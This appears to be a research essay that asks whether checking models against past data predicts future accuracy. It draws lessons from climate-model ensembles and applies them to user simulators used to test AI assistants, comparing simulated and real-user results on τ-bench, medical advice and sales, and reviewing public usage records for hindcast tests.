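For global temperature, groups of models chosen for their past accuracy did worse than the average group of the same size picked at random. Ranking the models by their linear trend also showed that a good rank in one 20-year period was no sign of a good rank in the next. On average, 62% of the eight best models in one period fell out of the top eight in the next. If the second ranking were pure chance, the figure would be 53%, since nine of the 17 places are outside the top eight.

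The choice of periods explains much of the apparent conflict with the results of Li, Zwiers and Zhang. Most of the periods fall before 1980, when greenhouse warming was weaker and the cooling from aerosols was changing. They are also short, and very few would meet the criteria of Tokarska and colleagues for a test of this kind. Reifen and Toumi suspect that different feedbacks matter at different times. Sea ice may dominate in one period and El Niño in another, and different models do best under each.

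In a separate test of forecasts for 1980–1999, using 10-year averages, the best selected group had a slightly smaller error than the full ensemble (0.05°C against 0.06°C), but it was more accurate in only 60% of the test periods. So even in more favourable decades, keeping the top few models gained very little over such short horizons. One reason is that the errors of different models partly cancel in the full average, and a small selected group loses some of that benefit.

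### Relations that weakened in newer models

An emergent constraint can also fail because the relation existed only in the models where researchers found it. Each new round of CMIP provides models for an out-of-sample check. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues recalculated 11 published constraints on ECS in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (2020), using the CMIP6 models, which none of the original studies had used. Ten of the 11 rely directly or indirectly on cloud processes.

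Nearly all of the 11 relations were weaker in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. Eight were statistically significant in CMIP5 but only five in CMIP6, and the resulting ranges for equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) were 51% wider on average. One constraint, which uses the size and persistence of year-to-year temperature swings, explained 31% of the variation in ECS among CMIP5 models and 1% among CMIP6 models.

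A constraint based on how low clouds respond to seasonal changes in sea temperature went the other way, rising from 5% to 62%. It had explained 38% with only the CMIP5 models from the original study, but adding 11 more CMIP5 models reduced this to 5%. A relation that changes this much with the choice of models is hard to trust, even when it looks strong.

Chance is one likely cause. Climate models produce so many variables that, with only a few dozen models, some will correlate with ECS by accident. Schlund and colleagues also point to a change in the source of the spread in ECS. Much of it came from low clouds over subtropical oceans in CMIP5, but clouds over the Southern Ocean became more important in CMIP6. Measurements of subtropical clouds can do little to narrow the spread caused by other clouds.

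The warming trend has been more stable. Tokarska and colleagues obtained similar results from both rounds. Schlund and colleagues suggest this is because the global trend and climate sensitivity both reflect the sum of all feedbacks, so the relation between them can hold when a different feedback becomes the main source of disagreement between models.

### Errors that all models share

A pseudo-observation test cannot detect an error that every model shares, because the simulated reality has that error too. Li, Zwiers and Zhang give the example of a shared error about outside influences on the climate that becomes apparent only when those influences are much stronger than they are today. The historical record would contain no sign of this error, so no method based on that record could correct it.

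The relation between past and future warming can also change. *Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity and Transient Climate Response biased low in historical simulations* estimates the sensitivity of eight CMIP6 models from the heat budget of each model's simulated past. These estimates were generally too low, by 12% for both ECS and TCR, because feedbacks and ocean heat uptake change over time. Methods that derive the relation from the models can allow for such a change, but only if the models simulate it correctly.

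In recent decades, the eastern tropical Pacific has warmed less than most models simulate, which has held back the global trend. Liang treated this shortfall as internal variability and removed its influence from the measured trend. This raised the forecast of future warming and brought it much closer to forecasts based on observed clouds, which tend to favour hotter models.

If the cool eastern Pacific is noise, the raw trend makes hot models look worse than they are. But it could be partly a response to human influence that the models fail to reproduce. Removing it would then be a mistake, and the models could not be used to predict how the pattern will develop.

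### Climate models that learn from data

Most climate models calculate the weather from physical equations. Some newer ones learn it from past records, which makes them more like a user simulator trained on conversation logs. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of these AI models from six groups. The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) required developers to train on a reconstruction of the world's weather for 1979–2014 and keep 2015–2024 for testing. The models received the observed sea temperatures for both periods and simulated the atmosphere above.

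In *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn 2026), most of the AI climate models came closer to the observed average climate than a conventional model did, and the best halved the error for quantities such as air temperature near the surface. Their trends were less reliable. Some models reproduced the additional warming of 2015–2024, but three clearly underestimated it, and two of those three had also missed much of the warming in their training years. When the researchers made the whole ocean 2 or 4°C warmer, the models' results differed widely, and some were physically implausible.

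Observed warming over land was 0.96°C for 1981–2014. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, found that 90% of the runs from physics-based models fell between 0.63 and 1.06°C, while the 90% range for the AI models was −0.28 to 1.18°C. They also examined a natural cycle in the winds high above the equator. One AI model, cBottle-1.3, had a correlation with the observed cycle of 0.98 during the training years but −0.1 after 2014, so it had reproduced the record of the cycle without the mechanism that produces it.

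Training methods may contribute to these problems. Developers mostly train such models to keep errors small over a few days, and *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that this does not guarantee an accurate forced response over decades. The same caution seems reasonable for a user simulator trained to predict a person's next message.

### When past fit is a good guide

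Li, Zhang and Jiang set two conditions for a useful measure of past performance. It must capture the response to an outside driver clearly enough to separate that response from internal variability, and it must be related to the future quantity of interest. The other studies suggest dividing and adding to these conditions to make five.

1. *A known mechanism links the past quantity to the future one.* For global temperature, this is the set of feedbacks that amplify warming in both periods. The argument for it should come from physics and not from the correlation alone.
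2. *The same driver dominates both periods.* For global temperature since about 1980, this is greenhouse gases. A model's response to aerosols in 1950 is a poorer guide.
3. *The signal stands out from the noise.* This takes a long record, a large area, or both.
4. *The models differ in the relevant way.* Whatever makes them disagree about the future must also make them disagree about the past. If all of them had the same climate sensitivity, their past trends would differ only for other reasons, and selecting on those trends would not improve the forecast.
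5. *Reality resembles a draw from the ensemble*, as Ribes and colleagues assume. Pseudo-observation tests cannot check this, because every reality in them is a model.

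## Do results with simulated users predict results with real people?

Developers of AI assistants can check a simulator much sooner than climate scientists can check a forecast for 2090. They can give simulated users and real people the same tasks with the same assistant, then compare the results. This directly measures how well the simulator predicts results with real people. It also tests whether the simulators that behave most like people give the most accurate results, which developers must assume when they rely on a hindcast check.

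### How τ-bench scores a conversation

Two of the main comparisons use τ-bench, the customer-service test. In one of its retail tasks, a customer wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one. The customer wants to hear every option and its price, will take the most expensive, and also wants to exchange a garden hose. The agent has to learn all this from the conversation, then use software tools to look up the orders in a database and change them while following the shop's policies.

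A program then checks that the database is in exactly the state the task specifies and that the agent's messages contain any information the customer had to obtain, such as a price. The agent gets no credit unless it passes both checks.

With this design, researchers can easily replace the simulator with a person by giving that person the customer's instructions and keeping the agent and scoring the same. Any difference in the success rate then comes from the user or from chance.

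However, the score does not measure whether customers are satisfied. When Zhou and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had completed the task, they judged it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those marked as passes. A simulator that predicts the τ-bench success rate perfectly could still poorly predict what customers would think of the agent.

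### Calibration error across dialects and countries

An average success rate can hide errors. If a simulator makes hard tasks look too hard and easier ones too easy, the average may still come out right. The calibration error avoids this because it takes the gap separately in each difficulty group:

ECE = Σ w_b × |s_b(simulated) − s_b(real)|

where s_b is the agent's success rate in group b and w_b is the group's share of the total.

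In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues calculated this error for 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o was the agent throughout and also played the simulated customer. To choose these tasks, the researchers ran every τ-bench retail task five times and picked three for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most combinations of age group with dialect or country. Each person did four of the 18 tasks.

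The agent's success rate with simulated customers was exactly 50% because of how the researchers picked the tasks. With US participants it was 45.2%, a difference of 4.8 percentage points, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. These gaps of about 31 and 21 points are in opposite directions, so they largely cancel in the average.

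The gap on the hardest tasks is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers sorted the tasks with the same five runs that supplied the simulated success rates. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has about a one in three chance of failing all five runs, which would give the task a simulated success rate of zero. More runs per task would remove most of this effect.

The results differed a good deal between groups of people.

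| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American dialects remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education and experience with AI. The gap was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The study compared White speakers of the standard dialect with Black speakers of the other, so it cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of race. The differences between countries were not significant.

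Every row of the table uses the same simulated customer, and its single success rate of 50% cannot be right for all the groups, whose rates range from 39% to 51%. A tester would need a simulated population with the same variety as the real one, but describing that variety in a prompt did not reliably help. Giving the simulated customer a typical Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points. The equivalent change for Kenya raised the error by 8.6 points, and for Nigeria it made almost no difference.

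The researchers also told the simulated customer to be less polite, because it used words such as "please" and "sorry" in 39.2% of its messages, compared with 19.9% for people. This improved calibration for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but worsened it for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerian participants.

The agent's success rate also depended on which model played the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. That difference of about nine points may well be larger than the gap between two competing agents.

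Simulated and real customers also exposed different weaknesses. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, matched for difficulty, and decided who was at fault in each. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations, and the customer alone in 40.0%. With real people, the agent alone was at fault in 24.5% and the customer alone in 62.2%, because people misunderstood the agent or followed their instructions only in part. A developer who used the simulated failures to decide what to fix would work on the agent's mistakes with tools and orders, and might overlook its trouble with confused or imprecise customers.

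### Real people on all 165 tasks

Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated user with real people on all 165 retail and airline tasks in τ-bench. Three people from the United States did each task with GPT-5.2 as the agent, which gave 495 conversations. The team then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, but it did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one of them. As customers, these models are easier to serve than people. One person trying to return an air purifier answered the agent's question with only a name and a postcode, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences with all the necessary details and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

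Four of the 31 simulators were models that developers had trained to imitate people, and the agent succeeded less often with each of them than with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happened on the customer-service tasks because these small models have trouble following complicated instructions. One of the four, UserLM-8b, sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. Its calibration error was 14.0 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for GPT-4o. UserLM-8b had also lowered GPT-4o's score on mathematics and programming tasks. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, interprets such a drop as a gain in realism. UserLM-8b may still be the better simulator for mathematics and programming, but a lower success rate cannot establish that without results from real people.

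The team created the User-Sim Index to score how closely each simulator matches real people, from 0 to 100. It averages six numbers. Four score behaviour: the user's style and how the user gives information, asks for clarification, and reacts when things go wrong. The fifth measures how well the simulator's ratings of the agent agree with people's, and the sixth is the calibration error, converted so that higher is better. The highest-scoring simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1, at 76.0. When the researchers compared groups of human participants with one another, they got 92.7.

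Knowing how the simulators differed from people, the researchers tried to correct one simulator, GPT-5-mini, with a prompt. They instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back, and show uncertainty and frustration, then tested it on 50 tasks.

| | People | Standard prompt | Realism prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words used in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
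| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a change of approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt brought the first two habits, politeness and how early the customer gave information, closer to those of people, but it overshot on uncertainty and moved the last habit in the wrong direction. The success rates also became less accurate, so a tester who had looked only at the first two habits would have preferred the worse version.

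The test used only 50 tasks, though. With its standard prompt, GPT-5-mini had a calibration error of 0.18 on these tasks, compared with 0.102 on the full 165. Calibration errors tend to be larger in small samples because the formula adds up absolute gaps, so chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel. Different groups of people doing the same 165 tasks had a calibration error of 0.081 when compared with one another, so no simulator could be expected to do much better than that.

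### Does resemblance go with accuracy?

Zhou and colleagues do not report whether the simulators that behave most like people also have the smallest calibration errors, but readers can work this out from the published scores. They can average each simulator's four behaviour scores and correlate that average with its calibration error. The User-Sim Index is unsuitable for this comparison because it includes the calibration error. A strong negative correlation would mean that simulators that behave more like people are also more accurate.

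| Simulators included | Number | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results table | 16 | −0.65 | −0.87 to −0.23 |
| Main results table, general-purpose models only | 12 | −0.17 | −0.68 to 0.45 |
| All simulators | 31 | −0.15 | −0.48 to 0.21 |
| All general-purpose models | 27 | 0.03 | −0.35 to 0.40 |

Across the 16 simulators in the paper's main table, those that behaved more like people tended to have smaller errors. Most of that correlation comes from two of the specially trained models, HumanLike-7B and HumanLM-opinion, which behaved unlike people and had large errors. Among the table's 12 general-purpose models, the correlation nearly disappears. This evidence suggests that resemblance to people would help a tester remove bad simulators but would hardly help rank the rest.

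Even the first half of that conclusion becomes doubtful when the other 15 simulators, listed in the appendix, are included. GPT-3.5-turbo has by far the largest calibration error, 0.339, but ranks 18th of the 31 for resemblance to people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the smallest error, 0.081, but ranks 29th. Dropping the five simulators least like people would therefore remove the one with the smallest error and keep the one with the largest.

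Simulators that resemble people more closely may still have slightly lower error. The ten most like people have an average error of 0.123, compared with 0.141 for the other 21, or 0.131 if GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded. The link is weak, so a tester who chooses a simulator by resemblance can expect only a small gain.

There are several reasons not to read the table as proof that no link exists.

- The intervals are wide. A correlation of −0.4 across all 31 simulators, which would be useful, is within the range. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the models come from the same few companies and are not independent cases.
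- The simulators differ little in accuracy. For 25 of the 31, the calibration error lies between 0.08 and 0.16, and a simulator's error typically varies by 0.02 to 0.035 depending on which group of people it is compared with. Noise of this size weakens any correlation.
- All the results come from one agent, GPT-5.2, on one kind of task.
- The behaviour scores are crude. They come mostly from counting words and phrases, and the plain average of the four is only one way to combine them.

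Some direct evidence supports the last point. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), damaged simulated users in ten ways, such as changing the user's goal or telling the user to approve broken work. They then checked whether existing scoring methods gave the damaged users lower marks than the undamaged ones. The behaviour score from the 451-person study did so for none of the ten faults, and methods from three other studies did so for five or six.

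The team's own method caught all ten faults, though it had an advantage because the same people designed the method and chose the faults. Even so, damaging the simulated users could raise some of the method's resemblance scores. The undamaged ones wrote more messages than real users, so cutting their conversations short brought them closer to the human average. A better measure of resemblance might predict success rates better than the one in the table, but testers can't assume their own measure is good.

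### Simulated patients

In customer service, simulators are wrong by perhaps 10 or 15 points. The error can be larger where users need help to understand their own problem. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as a student's sudden, severe headache. Participants had to choose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

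Models given the full description named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group named relevant conditions more often than the people who consulted the models, and chose the right response about as often.

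In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but many participants did not include it in their answers.

Simulated patients also have to describe symptoms and interpret advice, so testing with them might reveal these failures. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and assistant. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right response 57.3% of the time. Their rate for naming conditions was closer to that of real people than the models' rate on their own, but it was still nearly twice the rate real people achieved.

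The researchers also tested whether simulated patients and people did well on the same scenarios. For each assistant, they fitted a line relating the human score on each scenario to the simulated score. For the choice of response, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20. A slope of 0.33 means that where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, people scored about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not help predict the human scores.

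Bean and colleagues describe the simulated results as only weakly correlated with the human ones. This may be too harsh for the choice of response. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients were right either every time or never, so their scores vary much more than people's. This can make the slope small even if the correlation is fairly strong. The paper gives no correlation coefficients, but its margins of error imply values of roughly 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, assuming that they are 95% intervals and that each line has ten points. These estimates are very imprecise because they come from only ten scenarios. Still, the simulated patients seem to have given some indication of which scenarios people would get wrong, while greatly exaggerating the differences between scenarios.

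### Predicting which assistant is better

Many testers want to know which of several assistants is best and do not need the exact success rate. A simulator that adds ten points to every assistant's score would still rank them correctly. The two τ-bench studies cannot show whether simulated users rank assistants as real people would, because their participants talked to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated some of the simulated conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but no people talked to that agent, so there are no human results to compare.

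Evidence on rankings is more favourable to simulators. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) created SimulatorArena to test whether simulated users can replace people in judging assistants. It covers mathematics and writing tasks, with 909 conversations and 18 assistants, according to the overview by Zhou and colleagues. Simulators given a user profile agreed better with human ratings than those without one. But as Seshadri and colleagues point out, Dou and colleagues also used the human ratings to search for the profiles that agreed best. Some of the agreement may come from that search, so a test on new users and assistants is more informative.

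Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether simulated users produce the same ranking of AI agents as real users. They took 351 sessions in which real users had worked with agents on things like web apps, games and design assets, and had each simulator play those users with nine agents. For comparison, they ranked the same nine agents by the reactions of real users in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. A language model labelled each reaction, and an agent gained points when users accepted its work and lost points when they corrected or rejected it.

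The researchers compared the two rankings with *Kendall's τ*, which has nothing to do with τ-bench:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Nine agents form 36 pairs. The SimulatorArena method had a τ of 0.67, which means it put 30 of the 36 pairs in the right order, assuming no ties. Guessing would get about 18 right. A simulator the team built on Claude Sonnet 5 had a τ of 0.44, which corresponds to 26 pairs in the right order.

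The team also scored how closely each simulated population matched real users as a group, and how closely each simulated user followed the goals, requirements and manner of the person it imitated. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the ranking score combines the order of the agents with the size of the gaps between them.

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Resemblance as a group | Resemblance to individuals |
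|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena method | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Sonnet 5 with profiles | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Terra with profiles | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Luna with profiles | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench method | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

τ²-bench is the successor to τ-bench, and MIMESIS-9B is a small model trained to simulate users. Across the six simulators, the correlation between the ranking score and resemblance as a group is −0.06. For resemblance to individuals it is 0.55, but this is entirely due to MIMESIS-9B, which did worst on both. Among the other five, the correlation is about zero.

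Six simulators are too few for a firm conclusion. In addition, one language model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so quirks in its labelling could make the two rankings agree more than they should. Still, the results fit what happened on τ-bench. Some simulators give useful results, but a tester could not have identified them by how closely they resembled real users.

### Simulators built from real conversations

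Profiles seem to help most when they come from real people. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extracted 7,275 behavioural profiles from more than 14,000 WildChat conversations and gave them to general-purpose models. In a test on 600 conversations, with controls to keep the answers from leaking into the profiles, the profiles raised the rate at which simulated behaviour matched the real user's from 24.2% to 45.3%. In the same study, instructions written by hand, such as telling a model to be impatient, often produced exaggerated behaviour, to a degree that varied greatly between models. This is consistent with the realism prompt overshooting on uncertainty.

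On τ-bench, simulators with these profiles lowered agents' success by an average of 3.2 to 3.5%. This change is in the right direction, since most simulators make agents look too successful. But we don't know whether it makes the success rates more accurate, because there are no results from real people using the same agents. The evidence for RealUserSim therefore mainly concerns how closely its simulated users resemble real people.

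### Paid participants and real customers

Most of these comparisons judge simulators against the behaviour of paid participants. But someone who gets a few dollars to return an imaginary air purifier may behave differently from a person who wants the money back, and the participants in the medical study were not ill or frightened. Such studies show how well a simulator predicts the behaviour of people playing a role, which may differ from that of an assistant's actual users. Comparisons with what happened after a release would test predictions about those users directly, but they are rarer.

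Role-play makes it especially hard to observe people losing interest. A participant told to book a flight will not decide against flying, and a simulated τ-bench customer stops only when it has achieved its goal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied people who were free to lose interest, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for their child. The customer paid in 793 of these conversations.

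Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at several points, asked a model to write the customer's next message, and compared it with the real one. Another model rated both messages on a five-step scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4). On average, the simulated messages scored 0.09 steps higher than the real ones for customers who later paid, and 0.40 steps higher for those who never paid. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. For example, where a real customer wrote that they were busy, the simulated one might ask about the price.

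The error was largest after the agent made a sales pitch, when 45.3% of real customers and 75.2% of simulated ones seemed to be considering the purchase. A developer who used these simulated customers to choose between sales tactics would probably favour tactics too pushy to work on real customers. The study examined only single messages, so it does not show how far off a simulated sales total would be.

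Chen then told the simulated customers that they could be uninterested or impatient. The average error over all customers shrank from 0.24 steps too keen to 0.04 steps too reluctant, which would pass most checks. But the simulator had made both payers and non-payers more reluctant. It was now 0.10 steps too keen for people who never paid and 0.19 steps too reluctant for those who did, and the gap between the two groups was almost as large as before.

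## Which past trends in user behaviour could a simulator be tested on?

Each comparison in the previous section covered a single point in time. A hindcast check needs a record of how real users changed over months or years. Companies that run AI assistants can get one from their own logs, but everyone else depends on a few public records.

OpenAI publishes the longest monthly series. Its economists use a model to classify a sample of ChatGPT messages, and *Signals individual data* (2026) gives the share in each category from July 2024 to September 2026. The categories cover what people write about, whether a message concerns work, and whether the person is asking for information, having ChatGPT do something, or expressing a view or feeling. The clearest trend is the growth of private use. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% of the total in a year, according to United Nations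 University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, which summarises OpenAI's first study of such data. The work share kept falling until at least December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026).

Anthropic's Economic Index describes the use of its assistant Claude mostly in snapshots. Anthropic (2026) covers November 2025, and the next edition samples a single week, February 5 to 12, 2026. The September 2025 edition reported that "directive" conversations, in which people hand over a whole task, had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. The November sample showed a partial return to more collaborative use. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduces monthly figures, a higher sampling rate and a new classifier (a model that sorts conversations into categories). These changes will help future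 testers, but a jump between the February sample and the June report could come from the new methods.

WildChat contains the conversations themselves, from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. It has no official trend series, but a tester can build one by counting anything that appears in the text, such as how often people correct the assistant. The simulator UserLM-8b was trained on these conversations, so a hindcast that tested it on them would not be out-of-sample.

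| Record | Content | Span | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Signals | Shares of messages by topic, purpose and age group | Monthly, July 2024 to September 2026 | Business accounts, under-18s, users of the coding agent Codex |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Tasks, purpose, autonomy and success | Separate samples since early 2025, monthly figures from June 2026 | Users of other assistants, and business use through the programming interface in the earliest editions |
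| WildChat | Full text of conversations | April 2023 to May 2024 in the first large release, with a bigger one in 2025 | People who used only OpenAI's own site or app |

### Tokarska's criteria, restated for users

For user behaviour, the three criteria that Tokarska and colleagues set for a suitable period become:

1. The period is long enough for random ups and downs to average out.
2. No passing fluctuation, such as a school holiday or a craze for a new feature, looks like a trend.
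3. Apart from the driver under study, the things that influence users stay roughly constant.

Sampling noise is a minor problem for OpenAI's worldwide figures. According to OpenAI's documentation of the first release, the sample is 100,000 messages a month. With a sample that large, chance moves a share of 30% by only about 0.3 percentage points either way, while the work share fell by more than 17 points in a year.

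The series so far covers little more than two years. Tutoring makes up roughly a tenth of ChatGPT messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, so school terms probably move the shares every year. A tester can remove most of this effect by comparing September with September, but the series has only three Septembers.

New features can cause temporary changes in use. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) links a rise in multimedia messages, to 7.8% of the total, to the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. Having a dated cause makes this trend appealing as a test, but some people may have tried the new image tool and then lost interest, and a few months of data cannot show how many. OpenAI also describes multimedia use as rising throughout the year to date, so part of the increase came before the release.

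The third criterion is the hardest to meet. Models, features and prices change within weeks of one another, and users discover new uses in the meantime. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* attributes the growing activity of existing users to both better models and newly found uses, but gives no estimate of how much each contributed.

Some activity also drops out of the record when users move to other products. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. A programmer who moved to Codex but kept asking for the same things would lower the share of technical work in the ChatGPT record. A simulator that correctly predicted no change in this person's requests would then score badly.

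The mix of users also changes. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 or over rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of active users. Newcomers can therefore shift average behaviour even if nobody changes their habits.

Following the same accounts over time would reduce this problem, and OpenAI has done so for accounts opened from October 2025. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than in their first weeks and had tried twice as many kinds of task. This trend would be a good test of simulated users who remember their earlier conversations. But the number of kinds of task a person has ever tried cannot fall, so some rise is certain. Also, because the data end in May 2026, only accounts opened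 before December 2025 had reached six months. Those people all went through the same product releases at about the same stage, so it is hard to separate the effect of experience from that of the releases.

### What the privacy filters remove

OpenAI adds random noise to its counts so that nobody can learn much about any single message. By the published formula, the noise is at most a couple of dozen messages, which is negligible in a sample of 100,000. It matters more in small groups, where sampling error is already large. In a group of 300 messages, sampling error alone can move a 30% share by about 5 points.

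A more serious limitation is that OpenAI publishes only shares of messages. These figures do not link a message to the reply before it or to the same person's next message, so nobody can use them to find out what people do after a wrong answer, which is one of the main things a simulated user has to get right.

OpenAI publishes the prompts its model uses to label the messages. A tester can apply the same prompts to simulated messages, so that the shares of real and simulated messages in each category are based on the same definitions. Tokarska and colleagues took a similar step when they corrected for the difference between water and air temperatures. The match will be imperfect if the tester's labelling model differs from OpenAI's.

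### A dated log of what changed

Climate modelling centres run their models on the same record of emissions, so differences between the simulated trends come mainly from the models. Similarly, every user simulator would receive the same dated log of everything outside the users that might have changed their behaviour. The log would list model releases, the default model on each plan, prices, usage limits, new features, interface changes, school terms and launches by rival companies. An invented entry might read: "March 14: the daily limit on images for free users rises from 3 to 10."

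A format for such a log already exists. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which simulated people live through a dated schedule. A *scheduled event* changes some quantity in their surroundings, for everyone or a chosen group. A *broadcast* gives a chosen audience a piece of news for a limited time. At each step, the simulated people see whatever applies to them, recall their own recent actions (eight steps by default), and act. The platform's data service returns only what was public in a given month, so a simulated person in March cannot read April's news.

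In a log for an AI assistant, a price cut would be a scheduled event and a launch announcement would be a broadcast. Simulated users can learn from the log that a new model has arrived, but they must converse with the model before they can react to its answers.

The platform can also replay a run up to some date and then continue it twice, once with an event and once without. The difference is the simulated effect of that event:

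Δₜ = Y′ₜ − Yₜ

where Y′ₜ is the measured quantity at step t with the event, and Yₜ is the same quantity without it. A tester could estimate in this way how much a simulator attributes to the image release and how much to a price cut in the same month. But real users lived through only one history, so the record can confirm the combined effect and not the division. Zhang and colleagues state this limit themselves. Such differences hold inside the simulation, under its assumptions, and claims about causes in the real world need outside evidence.

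Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that a language model's training data may already describe the past events in a test. Physical climate models do not have this problem. Removing names and dates from the prompt may not help, because the model can often infer which events are meant. A tester can avoid the problem by using only the period after the model's *training cutoff*, the date at which its training data end. However, as *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* points out, the model knows nothing about events and attitudes after that date, so the log has to supply them.

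This restriction shortens the usable record further. If a simulator's training data end in March 2026, six months of OpenAI's series remain to test it on. An older model would allow a longer test, but its score may be a poor guide to how well the newer model that the tester wants to use would perform.

### Choosing a trend that bears on the test

A simulator could reproduce one of these trends and still be useless for a particular test. The tester needs a reason to think that whatever caused the past change in users will also affect the test's result. In climate modelling, the feedbacks that link past and future warming provide such a reason.

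Changes in topic are the easiest trend to find. In the year from July 2024, the share of ChatGPT messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, and the share about writing fell from 36% to 24%. Suppose an assistant fails on 5% of writing requests, 15% of requests for information and 10% of everything else. The change in topics would raise its overall failure rate from 8.9% to 10.0%, even if neither the assistant nor the way people talk to it changed. This trend therefore matters to a developer forecasting the total number of failures, but it doesn't measure whether people notice a failure, correct it or give up.

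Simulators that receive their goals from the tester, such as the τ-bench customers and UserLM-8b, cannot produce a trend in topics. The tester sets the mix of topics, so matching the observed trend shows only that the tester set the right mix.

The table pairs some purposes of a test with trends that plausibly bear on them.

| What the tester wants to know | Relevant past trend | Public source |
|---|---|---|
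| Which requests the assistant will receive | Shares of topics and of private use | OpenAI |
| How it performs when people hand over whole tasks | Share of "doing" messages or directive conversations | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| How it copes with vague requests | Amount of detail in people's first messages | WildChat |
| What happens after it makes a mistake | Share of mistakes that people correct, or after which they leave | WildChat, once someone has identified the mistakes |

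The last two rows are usually the most relevant to tests of safety or reliability, and both require conversation text. Of the three records, only WildChat includes it. A company with its own logs is much better placed to run these checks, particularly if it has kept its old models.

### Simulations of change over time

Zhang and colleagues compare several of their simulations with real data spanning months or years. None of the simulated people use an AI assistant, but the results show what a hindcast of simulated behaviour can look like and how it can go wrong.

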